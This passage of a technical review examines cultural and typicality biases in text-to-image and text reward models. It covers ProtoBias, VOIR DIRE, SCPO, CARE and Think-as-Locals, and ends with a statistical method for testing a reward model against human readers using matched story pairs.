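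The percentages don't reliably show which reward model is most biased, because ReNO gives each score a different weight, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPSv2. ReNO also changes images far more than best-of-N, which only chooses among images the generator has already made.

When Abdel Magid and colleagues maximised PickScore for prompts that specified a man or a woman, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

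None of this shows whether the biases came from the raters. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) provides some evidence that preference training can add bias. PickScore, HPSv3 and two other models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces, while CLIP and the LAION Aesthetics predictor did not. Several of the preference models started out as CLIP, so this bias probably came from the preference data. The paper notes, however, that its method of editing faces may produce better images for some features than for others.

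### Typical but wrong images

A reward model that scores a male pilot above a female one may simply be favoring what pilots usually look like. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested whether typical looks can outweigh a mistake. Each pair in its benchmark, ProtoBias, contains one image that fits the prompt but shows an unusual example of the category, and another that shows a typical example but gets one detail of the prompt wrong.

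In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond with a single small branch in the background. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect one shows a cat and a branch that does not match the prompt. Other pairs contrast a penguin with a robin, or a tuk-tuk with a car.

For images of people, Roy and colleagues used common associations between groups and traits. If the prompt mentions a rich person, the correct image might show a Nigerian, while the incorrect one might show an American with the wrong number of objects on the desk. They do not claim that any nationality, religion or sexual orientation is more typical of people in general.

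Language models wrote the descriptions, and three image generators made images from them. 45,400 pairs remained after two vision models checked each image against its own description. Six people judged 900 of these pairs, 300 in each category. The table shows how often each scorer failed to rank the correct image first.

| Scorer | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human annotators | 9% | 14% | 18% |
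| ImageReward | 48% | 52% | 38% |
| HPSv2 | 75% | 62% | 62% |
| PickScore | 68% | 66% | 69% |
| CLIPScore | 75% | 72% | 68% |
| VQAScore | 49% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 44% | 49% | 46% |
| ProtoScore | 5% | 9% | 2% |

With 300 pairs, guessing would give an error rate between 44% and 56% in 95% of attempts. ImageReward's results for animals and people are therefore consistent with guessing. HPSv2, PickScore and CLIPScore did much worse than guessing in every category, so an inability to count branches can't explain their errors. They consistently scored the typical images higher.

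Typicality may not be the only reason, since most people would rather look at a cat than a cockroach. Roy and colleagues checked the images with two automatic measures of visual quality and found almost no difference between the correct and wrong ones (76.34 and 76.21 on the first measure), but these measures detect blur and distortion, not whether the subject is appealing. HPSv2's annotators had prioritized image quality over match to the prompt, so the model may have learned to prefer an attractive picture to an accurate one. Roy and colleagues told the six people in their study to ignore how common or attractive an image was. Testing pairs in which both animals are equally typical, but only one is next to the right number of branches, would show how much typicality adds to the error rate.

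The bias also does not have to come from raters. CLIPScore uses no preference data, yet its error rates are close to those of HPSv2 and PickScore, both of which are built on CLIP. Similarly, there is evidence that text reward models inherit a familiarity bias from their base models.

GPT-5's error rate overstates how often it preferred the typical image. The model rated each image alone on a four-point scale, and Roy and colleagues counted a pair as a failure when both images got the same score.

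ProtoScore is the researchers' own remedy, a small vision model trained on 12,000 examples from the same benchmark. Its error rate is lower than the human majority's, but this calls for caution because the correct image in ProtoBias is always the less typical one. A scorer could get every pair right by choosing the stranger subject and ignoring the branches. ProtoScore did learn something more general, since it beat VQAScore on Winoground, a test of matching similar captions to similar images, though it did slightly worse on another set of human ratings.

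The newer HPSv3 can also favour an image's looks over its match to the prompt. In an example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), the prompt asks for a black-and-white image, but HPSv3 scores a colour image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. *Position* (2025) describes a more systematic test with professional photographs that deliberately break the usual rules of beauty. Even when the prompt asked for that style, HPSv3 scored the photographs well below clean, polished images that ignored the request.

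### Do rare images get lower scores?

A generator that avoids typical pictures may score lower as a result. *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization* (2024) introduced MinorityPrompt, which adds an adjustable token to the prompt and tunes it during generation to make the image less probable under the generator. The resulting images tend to have more unusual and intricate details, and sometimes show people of a different age or skin colour from those the generator usually produces.

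*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (Kim, Wi and colleagues, 2026) compared MinorityPrompt with ordinary generation and with the paper's own method, MiPO, which trains the generator itself to produce rarer images. The rarity measure in the table is higher for images that the generator reconstructs less accurately.

| Method | Rarity | ImageReward | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
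|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.213 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 5.76 |
| MinorityPrompt | 0.231 | −0.026 | 0.241 | 1.53 |
| MiPO | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 4.41 |

All three reward models scored MinorityPrompt's images lower than ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues present the ImageReward and HPSv2 scores as an evaluation of human preference, but no people rated these images. The reward models may have penalized the images for being unusual, or the images may have been worse. Pushing a generator towards improbable images can produce uncommon subjects, but also odd anatomy and broken objects, which a good reward model should score low.

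In the 2024 paper's user study, 23 participants rated image quality at 3.86 out of 5 for MinorityPrompt and 3.87 for ordinary generation, but found MinorityPrompt's images far more distinctive (4.28 against 2.60). MinorityPrompt nevertheless lowered PickScore on all three generators in the paper, which is some evidence of bias. But participants rated SGMS, another method for generating rare images, at only 2.92 for quality, so rare images can also be plainly worse.

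ImageReward's results conflict. In the 2024 paper, it scored MinorityPrompt's images above ordinary ones on two of three generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Kim and colleagues used for their HPSv3 comparison. The outcome seems to depend on the captions or on how strongly the method pushes towards rarity. MiPO's images were almost as rare as MinorityPrompt's, yet ImageReward scored them above ordinary images, so it does not penalise rarity as such. HPSv3 scored them below ordinary images. People would need to rate the same images to establish which score is right.

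### Two rater pools that disagree

A reward model's score can also depend on which country its raters come from. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared raters from the United States and mainland China using a benchmark called VOIR DIRE, which covers food, fashion and architecture. Each of its 626 items is an image with a question about how good or appropriate something is, which raters answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the items show American subjects, and each of these has a Chinese counterpart. For example, two items have the same question about a festive meal, one American and one Chinese.

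Lee and colleagues generated all the images with the same model and settings so that lighting and composition would be similar. They looked for subjects on which the two cultures' norms differ. For instance, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while in China convenience stores are a source of fresh, reliable meals.

Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every item. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.86 within the American pool and 0.74 within the Chinese pool. The two pools' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on a typical item. The pools agreed about which culture each image showed, so they were not confused about its content.

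The negative correlation comes from differences between groups of images. American raters scored American images 2.20 points above Chinese ones on average, and Chinese raters scored Chinese images 0.85 points above American ones. Within a single group, such as Chinese food, the correlation between the pools ranged from 0.04 to 0.39. The pools therefore agreed slightly about which Chinese dishes looked better, but disagreed about how good Chinese dishes looked overall.

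This is fairly direct evidence that raters can give lower scores to images from another culture. A reward model trained only on the American ratings would learn to score the Chinese images about two points lower. But the gap is a poor estimate of the difference between Americans and Chinese people in general, because Lee and colleagues deliberately included many items that the two pools would rate differently. The ten annotators were also all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, which probably made the gap smaller than it would be between people who know only their own. On 30 pairs of real photographs, the correlation was 0.06, the same as on the matching generated images.

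### Compressed ratings or a cultural lean?

Lee and colleagues then had six AI models rate the items. Three came from American companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). The table shows how far the models' ratings were from each pool's average, in points on the five-point scale.

| Average error of the six judges | American images | Chinese images |
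|---|---|---|
| Against American ratings | 0.87 | 1.83 |
| Against Chinese ratings | 1.10 | 0.94 |

On Chinese images, the judges' ratings were much closer to those of the Chinese raters. This was true of both the American and Chinese models, so their ratings did not simply reflect the preferences of the country where they were built.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two failures. In a calibration failure, the judge does not use the whole scale. The six judges gave a 1 or a 2 in only 6% to 16% of their ratings. Suppose American raters give a convenience-store meal 1.5 and Chinese raters give it 4. A judge that gives almost everything a 3 or more will usually be closer to the Chinese rating, even if it has no information about Chinese food. In an orientation failure, the judge's ratings lean towards one culture's norm even after allowing for how it uses the scale.

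To test for an orientation failure, Lee and colleagues told the judges to answer as an American or as a Chinese person. They placed the ratings on a scale where −1 is the Chinese average and +1 is the American average. Personas moved the ratings in the expected direction, and the average error was 0.81 when the persona matched the image's culture, compared with 1.09 when it did not. But even with an American persona, five of the six judges stayed on the Chinese side of the midpoint for Chinese images, and the sixth, Llama 4 Scout, reached only 0.13. The language of the prompt made little difference.

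They also showed the judges five example images with human ratings, one for each mark from 1 to 5. On Chinese images, the share of 1s and 2s stayed at 11% to 13%, even though the examples showed what deserves a low mark, and the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. The judges' average position moved further towards the Chinese raters, from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. It made little difference whether the example ratings came from Americans or Chinese people. Adding examples to an American persona removed about half of the persona's effect, and Llama 4 Scout no longer crossed the midpoint.

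Lee and colleagues conclude that the lean towards the Chinese norm is more than a side effect of compressed ratings. Their persona test does not fully establish this, because the personas only partly fixed the compression. On items that Americans rated 2 or lower, even the strongest American persona gave ratings that low only 22% to 27% of the time. If a judge with an American persona gave the convenience-store meal a 3 because it never went lower, its position would be −0.2, still on the Chinese side. The judges also leaned slightly towards the American raters on American images, as expected if they simply rated everything high.

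Correlations are better evidence for a separate lean, because they don't change when a constant is added to every rating or all the gaps shrink equally. Every judge's ratings correlated more strongly with the Chinese pool's ratings than with the American pool's. A hard lower limit on the judges' ratings could still cause some of that difference, since the American raters' low marks for Chinese images fall in a part of the scale the judges rarely used.

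### From prompted judges to trained reward models

The six judges are general chatbots prompted to rate images, with no training on these raters' preferences. Their tendency to avoid low marks may not carry over to a classifier-based reward model such as HPSv2, which has no fixed scale from 1 to 5. Results with personas may not carry over either, since Elle found that descriptions of a group had little effect on classifier-based reward models for text. The judges also rated the Chinese images higher than the American raters did, which is the opposite of a penalty on unfamiliar content.

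The disagreement between the two human pools does carry over, because it does not depend on any AI model. If developers trained a reward model on both pools equally, it would rate the convenience-store meal at about 2.75, which matches neither group's opinion. If they trained it on one pool, the usual checks would not reveal a problem. Agreement of 0.86 would suggest reliable data, and a filter that removes items raters disagree on would keep most of the items that all the American raters gave the same low mark.

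*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test for trained models. Each prompt implies a cultural expectation, and a reward model is correct if it scores an image that meets this expectation higher than one that fits it less well. Lee and colleagues' paired images would allow a similar test, with a set of correct answers from each country, to show which pool's judgments match the scores from HPSv2 or ImageReward.

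## Training reward models on wider groups of raters

When a reward model has learned mostly from one group's choices, adding choices from other groups to the same pool does little for a small group, because the pooled score still follows the majority. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to preserve differences in preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides their methods into those that use information about raters to learn separate rewards for groups or individuals, and those that replace the single score with a distribution.

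### Filtering and weighting one country's choices

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train a separate reward model for each of seven countries. Their method, SCPO, uses PRISM's conversations and ratings, along with an existing "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. The method has five steps for each country.

1. Oh and colleagues turn the participants' ratings into pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.
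2. The global reward model scores both responses. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into $p$, the probability that the global model gives to the participant's choice.
3. A filter keeps only pairs where $p$ is below a threshold $\tau$. At 0.5, it keeps the pairs on which the participant and the global model disagree.
4. Each remaining pair gets a weight $W$. Let $d$ be the global model's score for the participant's choice minus its score for the rejected response, and let $\beta$ be a setting close to 1. Then

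$$W = \begin{cases} e^{d/\beta} & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

5. Oh and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the global model on these pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.

In one example, a South African participant asked how many countries use the death penalty. The participant gave 85 out of 100 to a response with a figure of 53, and 30 to one that began with a caveat that a precise number is difficult to provide. The global model scored these responses −0.06 and 1.02, so $p$ is 0.25 and the filter keeps the pair. With $\beta$ at 1, its weight is $e^{-1.08}$, or 0.34. Another South African chose between two poems about family that the global model scored 1.18 and 1.46. That pair gets a weight of 0.76 because the disagreement is smaller.

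The filter is meant to focus training on what distinguishes a country's preferences. The weights then reduce the influence of the largest disagreements, which Oh and colleagues consider more likely to be errors or extreme views. In their tuned version, $\tau$ is 0.7, so the data also include pairs where the global model slightly favours the participant's choice. Those pairs get the full weight of 1, which is more than any pair where the model and the participant disagree.

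### Gains by country

Oh and colleagues tested SCPO on participants whose conversations they had left out of training. They used two global models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Tülu 3 8B. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair in the same order as the participant.

| Country | OpenAssistant, original | Fine-tuned on all the country's pairs | SCPO | SCPO, tuned | Tülu 3, original | Tülu 3, SCPO weights only |
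|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 59.9% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 64.2% | 63.3% | 63.7% |
| New Zealand | 56.5% | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 59.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 67.8% | 62.7% | 65.5% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.1% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
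| Average | 58.5% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 63.4% | 62.5% | 63.0% |

With the OpenAssistant model, tuned SCPO was 4.9 points more accurate than the original on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on all of a country's pairs accounts for 3.6 of those points, so the filter and weights added only 1.3. Even that may be an overestimate, because Oh and colleagues seem to have chosen the tuned settings by their accuracy on these same test pairs.

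The paper's headline gain of "up to 7 points" is the difference between SCPO and ordinary fine-tuning for Mexico. The published percentages imply that the Mexican test set has 122 pairs, so the gain amounts to about eight pairs.

With Tülu 3, the weights alone added half a point on average, and combining the filter and weights reduced accuracy to 61.4%. The original Tülu 3 was already almost as accurate as the OpenAssistant model after SCPO. Much of the improvement outside Mexico may therefore have come from correcting a small reward model's general weaknesses, which a better model did not have.

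Oh and colleagues also compared the OpenAssistant models' scores with survey answers from four countries. On a measure where 100 is a perfect match, SCPO raised the result from about 83 to 92 or 93 for Chile, Mexico and Canada, and lowered it slightly for Australia. They left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary fine-tuning had done better there in the main test. A reward model can match a group's answers better simply because its scores become more or less spread out, as in Elle's survey tests. The nearly equal gains for three countries would fit that explanation. Comparing the Chilean model with Canadian answers would show whether it had learned anything specific to Chile.

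### Culture, noise or a mistake by the global model

SCPO's main weakness is that it defines a "true country-specific" preference as any choice that disagrees with the global model. If Mexicans had exactly the same tastes as everyone else, and each rater picked the generally preferred response 70% of the time, a perfect global model would still disagree with 30% of the Mexican choices, and SCPO would label all of them country-specific. PRISM has only one rater per prompt, so nobody can check whether a second Mexican would have made the same choice.

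Some disagreements are not cultural. Among the most extreme 5% of responses, Oh and colleagues found advice on serving cheesecake that ended in a block of code. In other cases, the global model seems wrong. A Canadian who felt too old to learn Japanese gave 31 points to a response about the language and 11 to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were the user. The global model scored the second response 6.25 points higher. The Canadian's choice is sensible, but it gets a weight of only 0.002.

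The results do contain some evidence of real preferences. When Oh and colleagues replaced the SCPO filter with a random selection of the same size, average accuracy fell from 63.7% to 60.3%. The disagreements therefore carry useful information about how other people in the same country choose. But people everywhere might share those preferences. Checking this would require training a model on another country's pairs and testing it on Mexico's, and the paper reports no such comparison.

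Training only on disagreements also shows why the weights are necessary. Every remaining example contradicts the model's original ranking, so the model learns to reverse its rankings in general. With the filter alone, the OpenAssistant model matched 63% of the choices that disagreed with the original, but its overall accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. Tuned SCPO matched only 29% of the disagreements and kept about 88% of the agreements. Oh and colleagues regard this as a good balance, but it is unclear whether 29% is too low or too high without knowing how many disagreements are noise.

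The weights have a cost when the global model is strongly biased. Suppose a country's raters choose story B over story A 90% of the time, but the global model scores A higher by $L$. With $\beta$ at 1 and no filter, a choice of B has a weight of $e^{-L}$ and a choice of A has a weight of 1. The best-fitting lead for B is then

$$\ln\frac{0.9\,e^{-L}}{0.1} \approx 2.2 - L$$

If $L$ is 1, the new model ranks B first. If $L$ is 3, it still ranks A first, although nine out of ten choices went to B. The filter would push the model towards B by removing the choices of A, but each choice of B would still have only 5% of the full weight. A severe penalty on stories from a region is therefore harder to correct with SCPO than a mild one.

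### CARE: a small set of native speakers' ratings

Another way to reduce noise is to use a few careful raters who know the subject. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) compiled 3,490 Chinese, Arabic and Japanese questions about culture. One asks whether it is bad to put 40 yuan in a red envelope, a traditional gift of money. It may be, because the Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

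Nine native speakers rated how well responses fitted local expectations on a scale from 1 to 10. Nine others rated a sample again, and agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92). Guo and colleagues had left out highly controversial topics, which probably raised agreement.

They then trained chatbots on the highest- and lowest-rated responses to each question, without a separate reward model. The table shows average scores on 150 new questions per language before and after training. GPT-4o gave the scores, which correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

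| Chatbot | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

CARE usually helped more than translated general preference data, even when those datasets had several times as many pairs. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, but Llama started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained the most.

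Guo and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that is missing for SCPO. They trained Llama on equal numbers of pairs about Chinese culture, foreign cultures or both. It scored 4.87 on Chinese culture after the Chinese pairs and 4.69 after the foreign ones. In the main experiment, it scored 3.78 before any training. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on pairs about Chinese culture. The choice of pairs mattered more in Arabic, where scores were 3.51 after the Arab pairs and 2.98 after the foreign ones.

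Even native speakers have gaps in their cultural knowledge. Guo and colleagues asked them which questions they could answer without looking anything up. Chinese speakers said they could answer 96% of the questions about social norms but only 50% of those about cultural entities, meaning specific things associated with a culture. For Japanese speakers, the figures were 87% and 17%. Raters from a region may therefore be able to judge whether a character behaves plausibly, but they would need reference material or specialist knowledge to judge whether a story gets an obscure historical figure right.

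### When every response is alike

More raters do not help if the responses they compare are nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the Community Alignment dataset, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a reward model cannot learn this preference from the religious raters' choices, however many of them take part.

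Chatbots usually generate candidates independently, so they tend towards the same default. Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four candidates together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. The share of sets with at least one response that leaned towards traditional values rose from 15% to 60% on average. The share with at least one response that put economic and physical security first rose from 30% to 53%.

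Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the change made different values easier to learn. They prepared three sets of candidate responses to PRISM's prompts: independent ones from one model, PRISM's original ones from 21 models, and varied ones from one model. They had GPT-4o choose the response that better fitted a given value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned chatbots on those choices. Chatbots trained on either of the first two sets expressed the value more strongly than the original chatbot in only about half of comparisons, while those trained on the varied set did so in roughly 70% to 90%.

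The same GPT-4o judge made the training choices and evaluated the results, so the experiment does not show that the chatbots learned what religious or traditional people actually want. But because the judge and prompts stayed the same, it does show that the candidate responses can be what limits the results. SCPO's training pairs came from PRISM's original conversations, so its country models may have missed preferences that participants could not express by choosing among those responses.

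The finished dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can check, for example, whether Italians agree with each other more than with Brazilians, and begin to separate national differences from noise.

Developers applying the idea to fiction would have to vary the stories' settings as well as their values. Four stories about a girl and her dog could express different values and still all take place in American suburbs.

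### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues avoid dividing raters into groups. They train several reward models and give each a share of the vote, so that the total vote for a response matches the proportion of people who prefer it. For $k$ reward models with shares $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1, the vote for A over B is

$$\hat{p}(A \succ B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

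where the bracket counts as 1 if model $j$ scores A higher and 0 otherwise. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if the average squared difference between this vote and the human proportion is small. If 74% of people prefer A, a single reward model that ranks A first casts its whole vote for A and has an error of $0.26^2$, or 0.068. Two models with shares of 0.75 and 0.25 that disagree about the pair have an error of only 0.0001.

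Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They train the first on the proportions of raters who chose each response. They then train a second model on the differences between the first model's votes and those proportions, adjust each model's share, and repeat. On four datasets, sets of two to four models usually had a lower error than the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

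That comparison counts only which response the single model ranks first. A standard reward model can also represent a 74% preference through the size of the gap between its two scores. Using several models helps because some of them rank B first, so best-of-N with one of those would return B.

This method needs several raters for each pair, which many preference datasets do not have. Having few raters per pair also makes the proportions unreliable. If a population is evenly divided, four randomly chosen raters have a 50% chance of splitting three to one. In one of the four datasets, the ratings came from models instead of people. Halpern and colleagues did not test whether any of their reward models matched a particular culture, so a preference for stories from West Africa might not appear in any of them.

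### Think-as-Locals: writing the criteria first

A generative reward model can apply different standards to different prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who created the CARB benchmark, propose Think-as-Locals, a method that trains such a model to write down its criteria before comparing two responses. The model lists what a good answer to the question requires, gives each criterion a percentage weight, and then compares the responses and chooses one.

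During training, the model writes eight such judgements for each pair. A correct choice scores +1 and a wrong one −1. A bonus is added if the written reasoning makes the model assign a higher probability to the correct choice than it would without reasoning. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring judgements more likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CARB's questions in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.

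| Model | CARB before | CARB after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.4% | 84.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 49.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 46.6% |

The 7B Qwen model's score on M-RewardBench, the translated general benchmark, rose only from 77.1% to 80.4%. Much of the larger gain on CARB probably comes from the training data, since about 45% of the examples were left over from building CARB and so closely resemble the test questions. When Zhang and colleagues retrained RM-R1, another reward model that reasons before choosing, in a comparable way, its CARB score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%. Think-as-Locals scored only 3.3 points higher than the retrained RM-R1, compared with 16.2 points higher than the original Qwen model.

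One of the paper's examples also raises doubts about how cultural the criteria are. The model compares two responses to a question about which observation on etiquette best fits Chinese people. One response describes guests as usually punctual, and the other describes arriving slightly late as common. The original Qwen model chose the second. After training, it chose the first, using criteria of accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%), which would suit a question about any country. Its choice changed because it now treated punctuality as the Chinese norm.

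Only about a third of the training examples in Think-as-Locals came from CARE's native raters, so it is mainly evidence that a reward model can learn cultural facts, and less a test of what happens when more people do the rating.

### Objections to training by group

Training reward models by country assumes that people in a country have enough in common for one score to represent them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that people's rankings of chatbots varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for political affiliation. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants agreed least about situations set in their own country. Outsiders may have agreed more because they relied on a simpler picture of the place, so high agreement among raters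 is not evidence that they know the culture they are judging.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities within a country. They also used English-language data, so their Chilean and Mexican models reflect people who chose to chat in English. Country can still be a useful category, since a Chilean model only has to predict Chileans' choices better than a global model does. But to justify grouping by country, researchers should also show that it works better than grouping by age or at random. Halpern and colleagues' method doesn't require choosing groups, but its reward models are unlabelled, so one can't tell whose views each represents.

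Some of a minority's preferences may also be harmful, such as a liking for insults about another group. Oh and colleagues intend their weights as a safeguard, but the weights depend only on distance from the global model. They would reduce the influence of an unusual but harmless taste as much as that of an equally distant harmful one, and would not reduce the influence of a prejudice that the global model shares.

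As a different safeguard, Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove reward models that disagree with the population far more often than necessary, with only a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. If even the best single reward model disagrees with 26% of choices, no model can disagree four times as often, so hardly any model counts as an extreme outlier. This method, too, identifies unpopular views rather than harmful ones. Developers who want to exclude harmful preferences therefore need a separate rule about content, which they should also apply to the majority's reward model.

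Finally, having a separate score for each group raises the question of which one to use. Halpern and colleagues describe three options for chatbots: show the responses favoured by different reward models or combine those responses into one, pick the reward model that best fits the user's stated preference, or choose one at random in proportion to its share. A benchmark could instead report a result for each group. However, separately trained reward models can have different scales, so if the Chilean model gives a story a 4 and the Canadian model gives it a 5, Canadians would not necessarily like it more than Chileans would.

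Sometimes the prompt makes clear which culture's norms apply. The reward models that Yuan and colleagues built for everyday etiquette receive the relevant culture as part of the input, so a single model can apply different norms. This works for advice about a German office, where the local norm matters. It is less clear that it works for a story set in Chile and written for a Canadian reader. Chilean raters are better able to notice a false detail, and Canadian raters can better judge whether the reader will enjoy the story, so a single score would have to combine two different judgements.

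## How to test a reward model before using it as a quality measure

The first step in testing a reward model is to decide whose judgement its score should predict, since Chileans and Canadians may judge the same story differently. "Quality" is too vague to test, but testers can ask adults in Burkina Faso which of two stories they would rather read and compare the answers with the model's scores. A benchmark for an international audience may need several such questions, with a separate result for each.

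Specifying what the score should leave out also helps. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that evaluation metrics tend to measure narrow aspects of quality, while reward models also learn other preferences, such as a preference for chatbots that correctly refuse requests. A well-written story about a civil war might score low because the reward model has learned to penalise violence.

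### Building matched pairs

The test needs pairs of texts that differ in only one feature (region, period or subject) and have the same length, fluency and accuracy. Both texts in a pair should suit the same prompt, such as "Tell me a story about a girl and her dog", because scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. Historical answers need more care than stories. Replacing Napoleon with Samori Ture in a short biography, for example, makes most of its sentences false, so a specialist has to write the second version.

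Language models can easily rewrite stories, but they also make changes nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite every review so that those starting with a vowel started with a consonant, and vice versa. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing the originals with the rewrites wrongly suggested that starting with a vowel lowered the score. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite.

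The researchers rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites, ignoring the original. The second rewrite restores the vowel, and neither contains typos. Both rewrites of the review above scored −5.6, and the estimated effect across all reviews stayed near zero however many typos the researchers had added. For regional content, one would move a story from Ouagadougou to Paris and back, then compare the two rewrites.

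Reber and colleagues prove that this works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of the feature under test. The first condition is doubtful for regions. If a language model has learned more about Paris than about Ouagadougou, its stories set in Paris will be more convincing, and a second rewrite does not cancel that difference. Someone who knows each place should therefore correct the stories before the test. Starting half the pairs from each setting is also sensible, because adding a feature can change the score by a different amount than removing it.

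A few control pairs would show how much of the gap comes from the rewriting. If moving a story from Paris to Vienna lowers its score as much as moving it to Ouagadougou, the unfamiliar setting is not the cause.

### Checking the readers first

People who know the subject then read both versions, in random order, and choose one. Ghafouri and colleagues list three conditions for such choices to be a useful measurement: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable over time, and the question does not distort those views. One can check the first condition by measuring agreement within each pool of raters, and the second by repeating some pairs a week later. The agreement check has to come before any comparison between pools, since two pools can each agree internally and still disagree with each other, as the American and Chinese image raters did.

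Poor agreement among readers can make a fair score look biased. Suppose the familiar version is better, by the readers' own standards, in 66 of 100 pairs, but each reader recognises the better version only 70% of the time. A majority of three readers is then right in 78% of pairs and chooses the familiar version in about 59 pairs instead of 66. With nine readers per pair, the expected number rises to 63. Reading errors like these move the expected number towards 50 but not past it.

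### Comparing the scores with the readers' choices

A reward model should choose the familiar version about as often as the readers do, even if that isn't half the time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used the double-rewrite method to build pairs in which one response had more of the feature being tested. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs.

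A reward model's lopsided preference for a feature is weak evidence of bias until one knows what people prefer. The tested models chose the response with more list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people tended to like those responses too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

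The same comparison works for regional stories. In an invented example, a team has 100 matched pairs, each with a familiar and a regional version. The regional version scores 0.8 lower on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 2.0. The 95% interval for the average gap is

$$-0.8 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{2.0}{\sqrt{100}} \approx -1.19 \text{ to } -0.41$$

The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the share of pairs in which the familiar version scores higher is

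$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8}{2.0}\right) = \Phi(0.4) \approx 0.66$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The reward model picks the familiar version in about 66 of the 100 pairs.

If the reward model picks the familiar version in 66 pairs and informed readers pick it in only 45, the score is biased for this use. If the readers also pick it in 66, a real difference in quality explains the model's preference as well as bias does, and the matching probably failed to make the stories equally good.

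The readers' total is uncertain too, so the team should look at the pairs on which the reward model and the readers disagree. If their choices were unrelated, the reward model alone would pick the familiar version in about 36 pairs and the readers alone in about 15. The difference of 21 is 2.9 times its standard error, $\sqrt{36+15} \approx 7.1$, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the readers had picked the familiar version in 56 pairs in total, the difference would be ten, which could easily be due to chance. A test with 100 pairs can detect a difference of about 14 percentage points, and one with 400 pairs about seven.

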